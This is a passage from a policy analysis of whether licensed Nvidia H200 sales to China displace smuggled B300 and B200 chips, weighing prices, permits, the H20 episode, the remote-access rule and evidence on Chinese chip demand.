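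But the comparison depends on the workload. H100-equivalents measure speed on 8-bit numbers, and many models can also run on 4-bit numbers, which the B300 processes at 14,000 trillion operations a second, according to Pan and colleagues. The H200 has no 4-bit mode and performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. For a model that works well at 4 bits, one B300 can replace about seven H200s. At the April price, that is $18,000 per H200 replaced, less than a licensed H200 costs. The H200 is better value when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, because the B300 has only about 1.7 times its bandwidth and cost roughly four times as much.

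Legal buyers also face burdens beyond the price. Besides the January rule's disclosures, they may face inspections. Kessler told Congress that buyers had to accept inspections, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), but he did not say whether any had taken place. Nvidia was reportedly demanding full payment in advance, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, so a buyer could have its money tied up while waiting for Beijing's approval. Beijing can also grant import permits on the condition that buyers also buy Chinese chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

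Buying a smuggled server requires no such disclosures, but Nvidia will not service it, and a company caught with one could lose lawful access to American technology. Pan and colleagues found that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. Renting servers from a Chinese data center shifts most of that risk to the data center. An approved company can therefore help pay for smuggled chips without owning any. Renting was also cheaper in the short run, since the April price of a B300 server equaled about three years' rent.

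Waiting for Beijing's permit can cancel the legal chip's price advantage. At the April rent, a year's use of one H100-equivalent was worth $16,700. Adding that to the $34,400 price of a licensed H200 gives $51,100, almost exactly what the smuggled B300 cost. The licensed chip was therefore the better deal only for a buyer who expected to get a permit within a year. If Nvidia bore the charge, the break-even wait would be about 17 months. Rents often include electricity and hosting, so these figures probably overstate the cost of waiting.

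A smuggled B300 at $170,000 per H100-equivalent makes little sense for anyone who can get an H200. If sellers do find customers at that price, those customers probably are barred from H200s, cannot get Beijing's permission, or need something an H200 cannot do. More American licenses would not help most of them.

### After the H20 returned

The H20's suspension and return in 2025 may not be a reliable natural experiment for whether losing the chip drove buyers to smugglers. Washington began requiring a license in April, and Chinese distributors started selling smuggled B200s in May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025).

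H20 prices give little support to that conclusion. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet Cailian, reported that H20s were still available after April. On July 15, the day after Nvidia said it would apply to sell the chip again, a distributor quoted 1.25 million yuan for an H20 server, almost the same as in early March. A severe shortage should have raised the price. Buyers may have had enough in stock, since Nvidia had sold billions of dollars' worth just before the restriction.

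The H20 was also a poor substitute for a B200. Assuming eight chips per server, the H20's July price works out to about 1.04 million yuan per H100-equivalent. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* puts a B200 server at 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or 150,000 to 175,000 yuan per H100-equivalent. A company training a model would have paid six to seven times as much for the same computing power by buying H20s legally. The H20's strong memory made it more competitive for inference, so any substitution was most likely there.

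DIGITIMES reported that demand for the barred chips was still strong after Washington relaxed the H20 restriction. This fits the price comparison, but the report appeared before Nvidia had received any of the new licenses. After receiving them, Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s, too few to take much business from smugglers. The episode suggests that buyers don't accept a weak legal chip in place of a strong illegal one, but it doesn't show how a large supply of H200s would affect the black market.

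### After H200 licensing began

Black-market prices rose sharply in the first half of 2026. The price of a B300 server went from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million by the end of April. By June, Nvidia's own B300 system cost more than 8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which relays a Financial Times report. Servers with A100s, a chip then more than five years old, had roughly tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan. Some companies were modifying gaming GPUs to run AI models.

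Washington was approving H200 sales throughout those months, but no licensed H200s had arrived by the end of April, and very few had by mid-July. The price rises therefore don't show that legal sales increased demand for smuggled chips.

Pan and colleagues' four industry sources gave other explanations. They said supply had dried up after American prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw in March. Demand was also growing, as Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use, measured by the amount of text processed, rose from 5% to 32% in a year. The Financial Times also blamed a Chinese customs freeze on the H200s that Washington had approved.

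Pan and colleagues report that uncertainty over H200 exports was one reason the price of B300s rose. If buyers turned to smuggled B300s because they could not count on licensed H200s, some of them would presumably have bought H200s had they been available. This is the most direct evidence of substitution so far, though it comes from people in the trade who may have been guessing at their customers' motives.

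Displacement would lower A100 prices, but their rise isn't evidence against it, because approved companies had not yet received H200s to replace their old chips. The rise does suggest that owners would be slow to part with their A100s. A company short of computing power will usually add new chips and keep the old ones running.

Deliveries from August onward were too small to be a good test of whether legal chips replace smuggled ones. The estimated 96,000 H200s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October provide a fifth of the computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate of what was smuggled in 2025. That estimate's range is so wide that the drop in smuggling would have been undetectable even if every licensed H200 had replaced a smuggled one. Fewer chips may have reached users. According to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, "several" large internet companies received about 10,000 each, which would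 total 50,000 if several means five. Those companies also had the most to lose by smuggling, so they may have been replacing rented chips rather than smuggled ones.

Ferreira reported that by November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price. Nvidia had just stopped shipping licensed chips to China, and the new rule on remote access had taken effect a week earlier, so the price should not be attributed to H200 deliveries. The highest asking price may also be well above what most buyers pay.

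The remote access rule tests the opposite case, because it removed a legal source of computing power. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were soon offering thousands of B300s. Two people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Asian data centers were also looking for American tenants, and rental prices had dipped. The rule appears to have left chips idle outside China while buyers in China were paying, or at least being quoted, very high prices.

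That gap makes smuggling very attractive. A smuggler who buys a server for $600,000 and sells it for $3.4 million can lose 82% of shipments and still break even, ignoring other expenses. In 2024, a broker charging a 28% premium could lose only 22%. The resale reports do not show that any of these B300s went to China, but BIS has good reason to find out who buys them. Closing a legal route may reduce China's total supply of chips but increase the part that comes from smugglers.

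Beijing could provide a better test of legal sales by admitting the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong. If legal chips replace smuggled ones, the black-market price of H200s should fall toward the licensed price, and the price of B300s should fall less. If smugglers are switching to more advanced chips, they should offer fewer H200s and more Blackwells. A crackdown on smuggling would tend to raise both prices, so comparing the two chips would help separate its effect from that of the legal sales. To make this comparison, BIS staff could record Chinese sellers' prices every week, starting before the chips arrive.

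### Does China already have enough chips?

All of these predictions depend on how many more chips Chinese companies want. In a May 2026 interview, Jensen Huang said that China "obviously has all the chips they need" and so did not need Nvidia's. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* also quotes him as saying that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence." If he is right, licensed sellers and smugglers should both find little unmet demand.

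Some evidence supports him. ITIF argued in December 2025 that China had about a quarter of the world's computing capacity and a surplus after a rush to build data centers. But Epoch AI puts China's share of AI computing power at only about 10%, so ITIF's figure may include a lot of ordinary computing. ITIF also reported strong demand for the H200, which could coexist with a surplus if the idle capacity is in the wrong places or consists of chips that AI developers don't want.

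Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, takes the opposing view that smuggling and Chinese executives' complaints of shortages are signs that the controls are working. Smuggling alone is weak evidence, because a few thousand determined buyers could keep a black market going in an otherwise well-supplied country. Stronger evidence is that companies are paying three times as much as before for an A100 server and rebuilding gaming hardware to run AI models, which they would not do if they had all the chips they needed.

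Huang's own statements about the H200 also weaken his argument. According to The Next Web, he told investors in March that Chinese customers had placed orders and that Nvidia had restarted production to fill them. Beijing's restrictions therefore explain the lack of deliveries better than weak demand does. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes a debate in Chinese media and policy commentary over whether to buy H200s for faster AI development or reject them to build up a domestic supply. Rejecting H200s would not slow AI development if Chinese chips were already plentiful.

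Huang may be closer to the truth about the military. He said that China's ability to secure technology for national security was "more than ample," and a military laboratory may need only a few hundred chips. If so, neither legal sales nor higher black-market prices would have much effect on whether the military gets chips, though that would not make it safe to sell them to the military.

Commercial users' main problem seems to be getting enough chips. The H200 has only about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, according to AI Frontiers, so a company could make up the difference by buying about a third more Huawei chips, if Huawei could make enough of them.

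Feith also suggests that some in China may be holding out for Blackwells, or already getting better chips through smuggling and remote access. If so, illegal and rented chips are reducing demand for licensed ones, rather than the other way around. Tougher enforcement would then increase legal sales, so Nvidia would have a commercial reason to want it.

If demand is as strong as the prices suggest, small legal sales will mostly add to China's supply, because buyers will take the licensed chips and keep looking for more. Legal sales would undercut smugglers only if Washington licensed, and Beijing admitted, enough H200s that nobody had to pay a premium for one. The 600,000 in Hong Kong might be enough, but they would also increase China's AI computing power by about a third over Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. Military laboratories and buyers who want Blackwells would still have reason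 to pay smugglers.
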